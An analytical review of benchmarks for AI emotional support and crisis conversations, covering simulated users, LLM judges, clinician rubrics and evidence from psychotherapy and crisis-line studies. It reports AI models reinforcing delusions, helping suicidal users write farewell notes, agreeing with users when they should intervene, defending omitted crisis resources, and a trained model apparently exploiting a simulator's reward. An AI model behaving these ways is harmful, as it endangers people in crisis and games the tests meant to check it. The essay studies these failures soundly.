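Five turns are too few to tell whether an improvement lasts. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) therefore had GPT-4o play help-seekers for 40 more turns after an opening exchange. The researchers wrote 328 upsetting situations and 1,152 events that could make them worse, and used 118 of the situations in the test. For example, someone who regrets past choices might be compared with more successful relatives at a family gathering. GPT-4o received up to three such events during a conversation, but the supporter had to infer them from what the help-seeker said.

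Another model rated how positive each turn was, and Tan and colleagues turned the ratings into three measures. The simplest is the average mood over the conversation. Among the 18 supporters, the averages in English ranged from 33.9 to 49.0, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100. Kimi-K2 scored highest, followed by ChatGPT-4o at 48.9.

The second measure, emotional trajectory volatility, rewards supporters whose help-seekers leave low moods quickly and seldom fall back. For every pair of a lower and a higher mood, it calculates

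weight × distance between the moods × (chance of moving up − chance of moving down)

and adds up the results. The weight is larger for lower starting moods. Take just two moods, low and high, with a weight and distance of 1. If a help-seeker moves up after 3 of 10 low turns and down after 2 of 30 high turns, the result is 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23. Despite the word "volatility", a higher value is better.

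The third measure, the emotional centroid, compares the average mood before each turn with the average mood after it. Tan and colleagues interpret the gap between these averages as a sign of consistency. But if s₀ is the first mood and s_T the mood after the last of T turns, almost everything cancels:

(s₁ + … + s_T) / T − (s₀ + … + s_{T−1}) / T = (s_T − s₀) / T

The gap is the overall change divided by the number of turns. A help-seeker who swings between despair and delight gets the same value as one who improves steadily, if their starting moods match and their final moods match.

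Tan and colleagues also report that distraction improved mood fastest. This could be a real effect, but changing the subject also changes the words that the sentiment model scores. A man who stops talking about his divorce and starts talking about his dog will sound more cheerful, even if he feels just as bad about the divorce.

To check the sentiment model, three annotators labelled each turn of nearly 2,000 existing dialogues as positive or negative. The model matched their labels about 90% of the time in English and 75% in Chinese. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a mood in English text, but it doesn't show that the moods GPT-4o simulates change as a person's would. The lower accuracy in Chinese also makes it hard to interpret the paper's finding that most supporters did better in English.

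### The simulated user as judge

An outside judge may reward a reply that sounds kind but doesn't suit the person who receives it. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who are each told "Don't be too hard on yourself" after giving a poor presentation. One may feel encouraged, while the other, a perfectionist, may feel that the supporter is playing down a real failure. EmoHarbor therefore asks the simulated user to rate the conversation.

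Ye and colleagues divide the simulated user into three roles. After each reply, a "thinker" writes private notes on how the user interprets it, how they feel and what they now want. A "talker" uses these notes to write the next message. At the end of the conversation, an "evaluator" reads the notes and rates the support from 1 to 5 on ten scales, including empathy and mood improvement. GPT-4o plays the thinker and the talker, and Qwen3-235B plays the evaluator. The user can leave before the limit of 15 turns, and Ye and colleagues count leaving early as a failure by the supporter.

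The study tested 20 models with 100 user profiles developed from real people's questionnaires. Every model scored higher for empathy than for improving the user's mood. GPT-4o scored 3.70 for empathy and 3.09 for mood, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.45 and 3.76. If simulated users can feel understood without feeling much better, a high empathy score is a poor substitute for measuring how their mood changes.

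Qwen3-235B, which also served as the evaluator, had the highest overall average, 4.13. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.01 behind, so Qwen3-235B could have come first because of even a slight bias toward its own replies. Ye and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-235B did well partly because the test is mainly in Chinese.

The check against real people is the best evidence for any of these scoring methods. Fifty participants each discussed a problem of their own with up to five chatbots, without knowing which was which, and rated each conversation. Qwen3-235B then rated the 183 usable conversations on the participants' behalf. Its ratings of mood improvement correlated with theirs at 0.43 when it was given only the conversation, 0.54 when it was also given the participant's profile, and 0.61 when the thinker's guesses about the participant's thoughts were added. With all three inputs, the correlations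 on the other nine scales ranged from 0.41 to 0.57.

A correlation of 0.61 is useful for something as private as mood, and the guesses about people's thoughts evidently helped. But real people wrote the help-seekers' messages in these conversations, so the check shows only that a model can estimate fairly well how a person felt from that person's own words. In the benchmark itself, GPT-4o writes the messages, and nobody checked whether its simulated users improve after the same replies that help real people. Comparing whole conversations wouldn't easily settle this either, since *Feel the Difference?* (2025) found that even real therapy sessions have almost uncorrelated emotional arcs.

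### Winning by suiting the simulator

All of these tests are partly circular. The language model playing the simulated person has learned what is supposed to calm people, either from its training text or from rules that another model wrote. It writes calmer messages when a reply fits what it has learned, and the test counts them as the supporter's success. If the model has learned that people calm down when someone names their feelings, a supporter that names feelings will win, even when the person being simulated would find it patronising in real life.

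The validation of Zhang and colleagues' emotion score has the same weakness. They report that the score correlates at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how a client experiences a helper. But DeepSeek-V3, rather than a human client, filled in the questionnaire by reading the simulated user's private thoughts, and it was also the default model for the simulated user. The correlation therefore shows that the model's emotion scores are consistent with the thoughts it wrote.

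Training a supporter model on the simulated user's reactions can raise its score substantially. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using the simulated user's final emotion as the reward. It used the simulator from *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the user in both training and testing. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, above GPT-4.1 at 68.2 and o3 at 62.7.

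Wang and colleagues also tested the trained model on everyday chat, using an extension of the same simulation. Its score improved from 37.8 to 62.1, but GPT-4.1 scored 77.1 and o3 scored 83.0. Some of what the model learned evidently carried over to new conversations, but its lead over the two larger models did not, even though the simulated users worked in the same way. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning what this simulator rewards in conversations about distress. A trial with a different simulator, or with people, would show how much of the gain was a general improvement in support.

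### A different civilian, the same officer

Using real conversations might seem to avoid this circularity. *DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,500 encounters between police and civilians from videos on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. It used 1,350 of the transcripts to develop models that could play civilians in police training, and kept 150 for testing. Training on real speech clearly changed how the models talked. When told to step out of the car, Qwen 2.5 3B said "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request" before this training and "I ain't getting out!" after it.

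In one test, the civilians talked with an AI police officer, and an LLM judge scored the result from 0 to 100. Scores up to 25 meant the encounter had escalated, up to 50 that it was contained but unresolved, up to 75 that the civilian had calmed down, and above 75 that the two had reached an agreement. The judge took off points if the officer repeated itself or sounded unrealistic. With Qwen 2.5 as the civilian, the average rose from 56.8 before training to 76.8 after. With a second judge, GPT-5.4, it rose from 55.6 to 75.2.

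The researchers trained only the civilian, but a reader could easily mistake this result for an officer learning to de-escalate, especially as the paper calls the score a "de-escalation rate" and the judge is told to assess the outcome of the officer's intervention. The officer was Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout, with instructions to use standard de-escalation strategies. Its average score ranged from 45.7 to 76.8 across 11 versions of the civilian. If two police forces had tested this officer with different civilians, one could have concluded that it usually failed to calm people and the other that it usually reached an agreement.

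Hasan and colleagues think the trained civilians respond more plausibly to the officer. Two experts, a police trainer and a crisis intervention specialist, found the trained Qwen's replies much more realistic than the untrained model's, but they rated individual replies, and realistic replies don't show that the civilian calms down at the right moments. The trained civilian may give in too easily, or the untrained one may have been too stiff to respond to anything. The researchers acknowledge having no evidence that practising with these models improves officers' decisions or reduces the use of force.

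### When the simulator knows the ending

Developers can test de-escalation by telling a simulator to play an angry person, but the wording of that instruction can bias the test. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators that learn from records of real conversations, each with a label such as "ends frustrated". Someone adds the label after reading the whole conversation, so it reflects what the old assistant did as well as what the user was like. A simulator that receives this label at the start of a new conversation will move toward frustration however good the new assistant is, a problem the paper calls look-ahead bias.

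They illustrate it with a shopping assistant that can recommend one of two items. Shoppers buy the better item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the worse one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations end in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the better item would sell to 80% of real shoppers. But a simulated shopper whose ending is first drawn from the old records still buys only half the time, so the simulation doesn't show the improvement.

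The researchers then compared four assistants that helped people choose shoes, running 500 simulated conversations per assistant with each type of simulator. The table gives the share of conversations in which the shopper became frustrated.

| Assistant | Real people | Simulator told "ends frustrated" | Repaired, average reactivity | Repaired, low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
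| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Distracted rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Validating listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

A developer could learn nothing about de-escalation from the results when the simulator knew the ending. Between 75% and 78% of simulated shoppers became frustrated, whichever assistant they met. The paper describes this as roughly six times the human rate, though for the listener it is nearly ten times. The listener frustrated the fewest real people but, by a small margin, the most simulated shoppers.

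The repair is to set only the person's starting mood and a profile of how they react before the conversation. At each turn, the simulator updates the mood based on its previous value, the conversation so far and the profile, then writes a message that fits the new mood. A low-patience profile might specify that patience drops quickly when the assistant misunderstands or rambles. The person's frustration can therefore grow or fade depending on what the assistant does.

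With average reactivity, the repaired simulator came within five points of the human rate for every assistant. It ranked the matchmaker last instead of the expert, but the human rates for those two are too close to rank with confidence. With low patience, the gap between the best and worst assistants was 29 points, compared with about 5 among real people, so differences are much easier to detect.

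However, the study had no group of impatient real people to compare with the last column. The wordy expert did worst with shoppers whose profile penalises wordiness, so the result follows partly from the profile. The researchers prove that their method removes look-ahead bias, but the proof assumes that the simulator's reactions are otherwise accurate. The method stops the simulator from ignoring the assistant, but it does not establish whether the profile describes real people.

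With the repair, testers also lose control over the outcome. If only a tenth of simulated people become frustrated, a tester needs about 1,000 conversations to observe 100 frustrated people. Starting with an angry person takes fewer conversations and is still fair, as long as the simulator isn't also given the conversation's ending. The forced setbacks in Yang and colleagues' simulator are a milder form of the same problem.

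### What the scores can support

This kind of test can support conditional claims. The shoe-shopping results, for instance, suggest that if people lose patience when an assistant misunderstands them or talks too much, the validating listener will frustrate fewer of them than the expert. Anyone who doubts that people react this way can change the profile and run the test again. This is harder when the help-seeker has no written profile and resistance is just a by-product of the model playing the role, as in the nonviolent-communication experiment.

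Claims are more credible when they hold under several assumptions. In that experiment, the prompt helped with all three simulators and according to both judges, so it probably makes supporters slightly better at calming simulated people. We can't tell from the data whether Mistral is better or worse than the others at de-escalation, because the answer depends on the simulator.

A neutral listener would make the scores easier to interpret. Tan and colleagues found that, without new setbacks, simulated help-seekers soon returned to a neutral mood with the models they plotted. Some of that recovery might have happened with any polite reply. A tester could run the same personas with a supporter that only says "I see, go on" and subtract:

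supporter's effect = change with the supporter − change with the neutral listener

If moods rise by 30 points with the supporter and by 25 with the neutral listener, the supporter accounts for only 5 of the 30 points. Subtracting the neutral listener's result removes the simulator's general tendency to show improving moods, but not a bias toward one supporter's style.

A person can also become calmer without becoming less dangerous. The man parked outside his brother's flat may stop raging once a supporter accepts his plan to stay, which would improve his mood score while raising the risk of a fight. Sun and colleagues wrote instructions for a judge to look for faults such as encouraging an unsafe confrontation, but their results tables report only how the help-seeker changed. A tester who reported the supporter's faults alongside that change would notice when a supporter had calmed someone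 by endorsing a dangerous plan.

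## Crisis benchmarks scored against criteria written by clinicians

A tester can look for faults more directly by having clinicians list what a good reply to a particular help-seeker must contain. The supporter then earns points for each listed item its reply includes.

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, apply this method to conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians give each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, and a reply either meets the criterion or doesn't:

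score of a reply = (sum of the weights of the criteria it meets) / (sum of all the weights)

Suppose a woman writes that she has been saying goodbye to her friends and won't be a burden for much longer. One supporter answers warmly but doesn't tell her where to get help. Another gives her a crisis line number but sounds like a form letter.

| Criterion | Weight | Warm reply | Stiff reply |
|---|---|---|---|
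| Acknowledges her pain without agreeing that things are hopeless | 12 | Met | Not met |
| Recognises that she may be thinking of suicide | 10 | Met | Met |
| Gives the number of a crisis line | 18 | Not met | Met |

The warm reply scores (12 + 10) / 40 = 55%, and the stiff one (10 + 18) / 40 = 70%. With equal weights, both would score 67%, so the ranking depends on which criteria the clinician considers most important. A system's overall score is its average over all the conversations.

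OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health questions, already worked in much the same way. According to the news site TechRound, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and the checklists for its 5,000 conversations contain 48,562 criteria. Flathers and colleagues, who drew their 610 mental-health conversations from HealthBench, note that AI companies now make it the core of the health testing they report for new models. HealthBench deducts points for replies that could misdirect someone. DistressBench has no negative points, so a reply with a dangerous suggestion loses only the points for the harm criterion and keeps the rest.

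### How DistressBench works

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the help-seeker's side of 718 English conversations. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, grief and uncontrolled anger, and the help-seeker is under 18 in 209 of them. In 299 conversations the help-seeker sends a single message. The other 419 use a fixed script, nearly always three messages long, and only the supporter's final reply counts towards the score.

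A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, drafted most of the criteria from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then rewrote them, keeping only 531 of 4,613 drafted criteria word for word and adding 1,731. The finished set has 6,901 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

The draft still influenced the result. Its instructions called for one criterion on each of seven dimensions. One of these was disclaimers, which tell the person that the supporter isn't a clinician and can't replace professional care. Most conversations therefore have a disclaimer criterion, whether or not the clinician would have thought of one. These criteria carry only about 5% of the total weight, and removing them doesn't change the models' ranking.

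Three LLM judges decide by majority whether a reply meets each criterion. Rein and colleagues tried all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models and kept the one that agreed best with three licensed clinicians on a sample of 75 conversations. One of the chosen judges, Llama 4 Maverick, is an odd choice because it came last of the 25 models tested as supporters. In a later check, it also preferred the clinician's reply to a deliberately weak one in only 66% of pairs, while every other model did so in at least 90%. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on Maverick, though. Three entirely different judges scored models 4.5 points lower on average but ranked them almost identically.

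### Compassion without the next step

Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, scored highest at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 41.2%. Example answers written by the clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria as they wrote. Their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but not how well a clinician would do without seeing them. The leading model met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

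The models did much better on some dimensions than on others:

| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassionate engagement | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Actionable resources, such as a crisis line | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

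The scores were 85.2% for compassion and 46.0% for de-escalation, which here means offering practical steps to reduce distress. A typical model writes something kind but often leaves out the steps that the clinician wanted. In any test that scores only expressed empathy, a judge would have no reason to mark it down for this.

These models rarely suggested anything harmful, and they hardly differed in how often they did. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* found the opposite pattern across ten models, which differed by 38.6 points in avoiding undesirable behaviour and by 15.9 points in showing desirable behaviour. Many of its 809 measures concern subjects such as learning and privacy, so being "safe" on this benchmark can involve much more than avoiding dangerous advice.

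In 35.3% of the DistressBench conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, its final reply missed at least one criterion about resources. Even the leading model did so in 15.9% of the crises it recognised. A reply that names a general helpline counts as a failure if the clinician asked for a specific service, so the 35.3% figure, which will probably be the benchmark's most quoted, doesn't mean that a third of people in danger would be left with nowhere to turn.

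To find out what these failures looked like, Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them, using a language model to code the conversations and checking a sample by hand. In 94.5%, the supporter had offered some route to human help, and in 77.0% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route at all, and 8.0% offered none that was adequate to the risk. We can combine the last figure with the headline one:

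share of recognised crises with no adequate route to help ≈ 0.353 × 0.080 = 2.8%

This estimate is rough because it is based on 16 conversations, but it better reflects how often models left someone without suitable help. The rate is still high for a failure that could lead to a death.

The rule that only the final reply counts also adds to the 35.3%. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the supporter had offered a route to help earlier but didn't repeat it in the final reply. Rein and colleagues give no credit for this. They argue that a criterion met only in an earlier reply doesn't help the person reading the last one. However, someone who received a phone number two messages ago can still see it on the screen. When the researchers gave credit for criteria met in any reply in 41 conversations, 202 of 1,500 verdicts changed, all but nine of them from "not met" to "met".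 The clinicians' labels agreed much better with the final-reply rule, but this is unsurprising because the researchers had told them to grade the final reply.

Models probably give incomplete guidance outside this benchmark too. Rein and colleagues cite a study using VERA-MH in which none of ten general-purpose models scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding people to human care.

### What clinicians agreed on

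The three clinicians who checked the judges agreed fairly well on whether a final reply met a given criterion, with a kappa of 0.640 when all seven dimensions are pooled. Pooling raises the figure because much of the agreement comes from some kinds of criteria being nearly always met and others hardly ever. For example, replies almost never contain disclaimers or moralise. The average kappa for a single dimension was 0.434. Agreement was highest for resources, at 0.771, because a reader can see whether a reply includes a phone number.

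Clinicians agreed least often on whether the supporter had recognised the distress. The researchers think the criteria were ambiguous. If a reply urges someone to call for help at once but never mentions suicide, one clinician may say that it obviously recognised the danger, while another may object that it never stated the danger. The instructions didn't specify which reading was right.

The same clinicians also rated 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe. Their kappa was about 0.03 for these ratings and about 0.05 for whether they would be willing to send the reply. They could agree on whether a reply contained specified content, but hardly at all on whether it was safe. Rein and colleagues withdrew this measure and deserve credit for publishing the failure.

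OpenAI had more success with overall verdicts in 2025, when mental-health experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI doesn't correct that range for chance. In its automated test, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. A single verdict of "compliant" is easy to report, but a developer can't use it to see what a reply was missing, as they could with a list of criteria.

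### Does a higher score mean a better reply?

The scores only weakly track whether a clinician would send a reply. Replies that a clinician would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, according to that same clinician, compared with 58.2% for replies they wouldn't send. A randomly chosen sendable reply would outscore a randomly chosen unsendable one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The clinicians also barely agreed on which replies to send, so their decisions are a poor standard for testing the score. Rein and colleagues therefore say that the score should be read as the share of criteria a reply satisfies and not as a measure of the care delivered.

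Longer replies also tend to score higher, since they have more room to meet the criteria. Within the same conversation, the correlation between score and the logarithm of word count was 0.43. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. After adjustment for length, it fell from first place to seventh, and GPT-5.6 Terra came first with 80.7%.

The adjustment may go too far, because naming a crisis line or helping someone plan for the night takes words. But 747 words is a lot for someone who is panicking to read, and none of the seven dimensions covers whether they could take it in. The true order is probably between the two rankings. Length doesn't explain the missing resources, however, since the shortest quarter of replies missed a resource criterion in 36.5% of recognised crises and the longest quarter in 33.7%.

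Another limitation is that the scripts are fixed, so the help-seeker's messages can't react to the supporter's replies. But when the researchers tried 18 of the scripts with four models, at least 90% of the help-seeker's messages were still plausible. Models scored lower on the scripted multi-turn conversations (68.5%) than on single messages (74.2%), but the longer conversations may just have been harder.

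Three-turn conversations may miss failures that appear in longer ones. In a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, testers tried to lead Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite into bad behaviour. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often the model agreeing with the person when it should have intervened. The testers weren't imitating ordinary help-seekers, and they tested only one small model, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen in normal use.

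Claude Fable 5's low score is partly due to empty messages, which it returned on 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the help-seeker's distress was escalating but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and people using the Claude app may not encounter it.

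An empty reply scores zero because a person in crisis may experience silence as abandonment. A test that checks only for harmful statements would have passed all of these empty replies. They also distort the comparison with the next version, Fable 5.1, which scored 71.6% overall to Fable 5's 69.4%. On the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 scored higher, 74.9% to 72.6%.

### When models defend their omissions

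Rein and colleagues also tested whether models left out steps because they couldn't recognise a better reply. They showed each of 22 models pairs of replies, one its own and one by a clinician, without saying who had written them. In each pair, the clinician's reply met a criterion that the model's had failed. The model first had to choose the better message to send. In a separate test, it saw the criterion and had to choose the reply that met it.

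In cases that made up 85.0% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but didn't consider it the better message. Cases where it couldn't tell which reply met the criterion made up only 4.1%. In explaining their choices, the models explicitly argued that the omission was right in 39.4% of cases where the missing item was a resource, compared with 5.3% where it was a sign of compassion.

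Style may partly explain this. The models preferred the clinician's reply 10.4% of the time, but when the researchers replaced it with another model's reply that met the same criterion, they preferred that reply 34.0% of the time. Recognising a better reply is also easier than writing one. Even after models preferred the clinician's reply and named what their own lacked, their rewritten replies met the criterion only 53.2% of the time.

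The models could still be right in some cases. For example, a man might say that he rang a crisis line last week and felt brushed off. A clinician may want the supporter to give him a number again because he is still in danger, while a model may leave it out because he could take it as another attempt to get rid of him. The clinicians agreed well about resources, but that doesn't show that the criterion was wise.

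The models' preferences don't settle the question either, because the training that led a model to omit the number may also have led it to rate replies without it higher. Clinicians at least know what has happened to patients after conversations like this one, so their view seems the better default when someone's life may be at risk. But only evidence about what people do after each kind of reply could show which is right for this man.

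### Transluce's mental health evaluation

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation used live simulations instead of fixed scripts. Its 157 simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, an average of about four for each pairing of user and variant. The users were in crisis, with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult cases, so the results don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

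A working group of more than 30 clinical experts, from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define the 14 behaviours. Half of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. Transluce reports each behaviour separately, so someone who disagrees about whether helping with a story about suicide is harmful, for example, can ignore that result and use the others. This would be harder with a single weighted total.

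OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic. This addresses a serious weakness of earlier simulators, whose designers had to guess how people talk to chatbots or borrow from therapy and online forums. But using this data doesn't show that the simulated users react to a good or bad reply as real people would. Transluce also got the data and special access from the companies whose models it tested, but it published its transcripts and a template of the agreements it signed with them, so outsiders can check much of the work.

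Newer models did far better than older ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%. The newest models also almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it, and they were more likely to connect the person with human support. The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the situation as a practical task. Some models would help a suicidal person write farewell notes to their family. A judge rating empathy could easily prefer such a reply to a refusal, because it might be well written and even tender.

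Transluce also tested whether results from the programming interface, which developers and most researchers use, apply to the apps that the public uses. Apart from banners pointing to sources of help, models were not generally safer in the apps, which supports relying on tests through the programming interface. But the banners could matter a great deal for criteria about resources. A benchmark that scores only the reply would fail one that doesn't mention a crisis number, even if the person sees a number in a banner above it. Transluce could test the older models only through the programming interface because the companies had withdrawn them from their apps.

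*K-Bench* (2026) also compared its simulated patients with real conversations between people and AI systems. Its conversations run for up to 20 turns, with the danger emerging gradually, and cover domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide and self-harm. It concludes that current models can perform "remarkably well". This sounds more favourable than DistressBench, but the findings may be compatible, because a supporter has many chances to ask about danger and offer help in 20 turns, while in DistressBench it must do everything in one final reply. Or the difference may reflect how demanding the criteria are.

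### MentalHealthBench

Most of this work concerns emergencies, but most people who ask a chatbot for support aren't in crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts, that also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and helping someone else who is struggling. OpenAI argues that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and measured success with broad criteria fixed in advance.

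Details of MentalHealthBench's composition are less certain because they come from DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese news site. It lists 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, 5,262 weighted criteria and experts from 22 countries. The help-seekers include teenagers, adults and carers. If the figures are right, each conversation has about four criteria on average, fewer than half as many as in DistressBench, so missing one will usually lower the score more. DoNews also reports OpenAI's warning that the benchmark is no substitute for professional care.

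Criteria are harder to write for conversations that aren't emergencies. If someone may be about to kill themselves, most clinicians would want the supporter to ask about safety and direct them to help. But if a woman is wondering whether to tell her sister that she resents caring for their mother, sensible therapists could respond quite differently, and a rubric may reward the approach of whichever expert wrote it. Covering a range of languages also makes criteria harder to write. DistressBench assumes American crisis services, and a criterion that names an American helpline would be useless to someone in Vietnam.

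### One warm reply, scored both ways

The warm reply to the woman who has been saying goodbye could do very well in a pairwise test. If 70 of 100 judges prefer it to the stiff one because it sounds as though someone has listened to her, its win rate is 70%. A developer can learn from this that the wording works, at least for these judges, but not that the reply gave her no phone number to call.

The rubric reverses the result, 55% to 70%, and identifies the missing step. It is less useful for judging the wording. The warm reply gets 12 points for acknowledging her pain, but a barely adequate sentence that she might find cold would get the same 12. The rubric also can't catch the omission of a step that its author forgot. If the clinician didn't include a criterion for asking whether anyone is with her, neither reply loses points for not asking, though an experienced judge comparing the two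 might notice.

When the list of criteria is longer, the total score can also hide a missing crisis line. In DistressBench, the weights for a conversation typically add up to about 120. A reply that met every criterion except a crisis line with a weight of 18 would score 102/120 = 85%, higher than the average score of all but one of the 25 models. Developers therefore need to check which criteria a reply failed as well as its score. In the three-criterion example, adding one sentence with the crisis number would raise the warm reply's score from 55% to 100%, while its win rate might stay at 70%.

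## Whether test scores predict effects on real people

Neither the warm reply's win rate nor its rubric score shows what the woman would do after reading it. A developer can treat a win rate as evidence of benefit only if supporters that do well with simulated help-seekers also do well with real ones, the replies that judges prefer make real people feel supported, and people who feel supported are better off later.

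Even fairly strong connections can leave little by the end of such a chain. If each stage affects the next and nothing else connects them, the correlations multiply:

correlation of test score with outcome = (simulated with real quality) × (judged quality with felt support) × (felt support with outcome)

If the first two correlations are 0.7 and 0.5, which are invented values, and the third is 0.28, roughly what psychotherapy research finds for empathy, their product is about 0.10. The true figure could be higher, since sound advice may help someone who didn't feel supported. These correlations also describe individual conversations. Averages over thousands of conversations contain much less chance variation, so a test that only weakly predicts one person's outcome could still rank systems usefully.

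### Simulated patients who ignore empathy

Direct comparisons of simulated and real users come mainly from airlines and shops, where an AI agent's success rates differed markedly between the two kinds of user. A training experiment with counsellors suggests one way tests of emotional support could go wrong. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, had 94 novice counsellors practise on patients played by a language model and randomly chose some to receive AI feedback too.

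Other language models scored the counsellors' messages before and after practice. Counsellors who practised without feedback became less empathic by 0.52 standard deviations, while those with feedback improved slightly. Louie and colleagues think the simulated patients caused the decline. The patients were consistently sceptical of suggestions, so the counsellors made fewer of them. But the patients responded similarly to empathic and unempathic statements, so the counsellors gradually stopped trying to be empathic.

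This explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it separately. Expert counsellors had helped shape the simulated patients' behaviour, so the patients weren't crude. If an AI supporter talks to a patient like this, the AI's empathy has no effect on the conversation, and only a judge reading the transcript can reward it. The test would miss any benefit that comes from a real person opening up after feeling understood.

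### Therapist empathy and outcome

The best evidence linking empathy to better outcomes comes from psychotherapy research. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples with a total of 6,138 clients and found an average correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes (95% interval 0.23 to 0.33). If both follow a bell curve and we pick two clients at random, the one with the more empathic therapist will have the better outcome about 59% of the time. The correlation varied considerably between studies.

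Ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than measures of empathic accuracy, which test whether the therapist can tell what the client is thinking or feeling. In an earlier meta-analysis with a similar correlation (0.31), Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found that clients' and observers' ratings predicted outcome better than therapists' ratings of themselves. This is encouraging for tests that use outside judges, because observers can evidently notice something that matters to the client. However, those observers rated sessions with real clients and may have learned as much from the clients' reactions as from the therapist's words, whereas in a live simulation a language model makes up the reactions.

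The correlation doesn't prove that empathy caused the improvement. A client who is getting better may be easier to empathise with and also rate the therapist more generously. The result may also apply less to chatbots. Many already score near the top for expressed empathy, so the small differences that decide a win rate may matter less than the difference between a warm therapist and a cold one.

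Particular empathic techniques predict client outcomes less well than overall empathy does. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of statements in which therapists reflect back their understanding of the client's experience. These statements didn't reliably help on their own, and their timing, delivery and fit with the client were critical. A rubric that awards points for statements like "It sounds as though you felt abandoned" could therefore favour a model that opens every reply this way, whether or not the person needs it.

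### What helped callers to crisis lines

Researchers have tested telephone helpers with simulated callers since at least the 1970s. *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers* (Mishara and Daigle, 1997) describes a 1974 study in which one person called ten hotlines pretending to need help, and a 1985 study that also used simulated calls. Both found that the helpers' technique fell short of the standards of a psychotherapy model. Mishara and Daigle point out that neither study checked whether the recommended techniques helped callers. ESC-Judge has the same weakness because its criteria come from Hill's textbook.

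Mishara and Daigle instead had observers listen to 617 real calls from suicidal people at two centres in Quebec. The ethics committees had forbidden recording, so the observers sorted each of the volunteers' 66,953 responses into one of 20 categories as they heard it. A statistical analysis divided the calls into two styles. In the "Rogerian" calls, named after the psychologist Carl Rogers, volunteers showed more acceptance and approval of what the caller said. In the "directive" calls, they asked more questions and gave more advice. They also reflected callers' words back more often, although this is usually associated with Rogers.

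| What happened | Rogerian style (391 calls) | Directive style (226 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's depressed mood eased | 16% | 10% |
| Suicidal urgency fell, where rated | 28% | 25% |
| Caller agreed to a safety plan and follow-up | 72% | 61% |
| Caller hung up early | 11% | 20% |

The difference in urgency could easily be due to chance, but the other differences favour the Rogerian style. Among people who called repeatedly over long periods, though, a more Rogerian style was associated with improvement in mood but not with falling urgency or more agreements.

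The volunteers' style may not have caused the better results. A caller who talks freely gives a volunteer the chance to listen, while one who is silent or hostile may prompt more questions and is probably more likely to hang up. The same observers coded the volunteers' responses and rated the callers' mood, so one rating could have influenced the other. The calls also came from only 263 people, but the statistical tests treated the calls as independent. Even the Rogerian calls included direct questions about suicide risk and a proposed agreement, so the study is not evidence for a chatbot that only listens.

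Observers saw callers' depression ease in 14% of calls and stay the same in 85%, though their five-point scale may have missed small improvements. Simulated help-seekers whose mood improves within a few turns are therefore a poor model of these callers.

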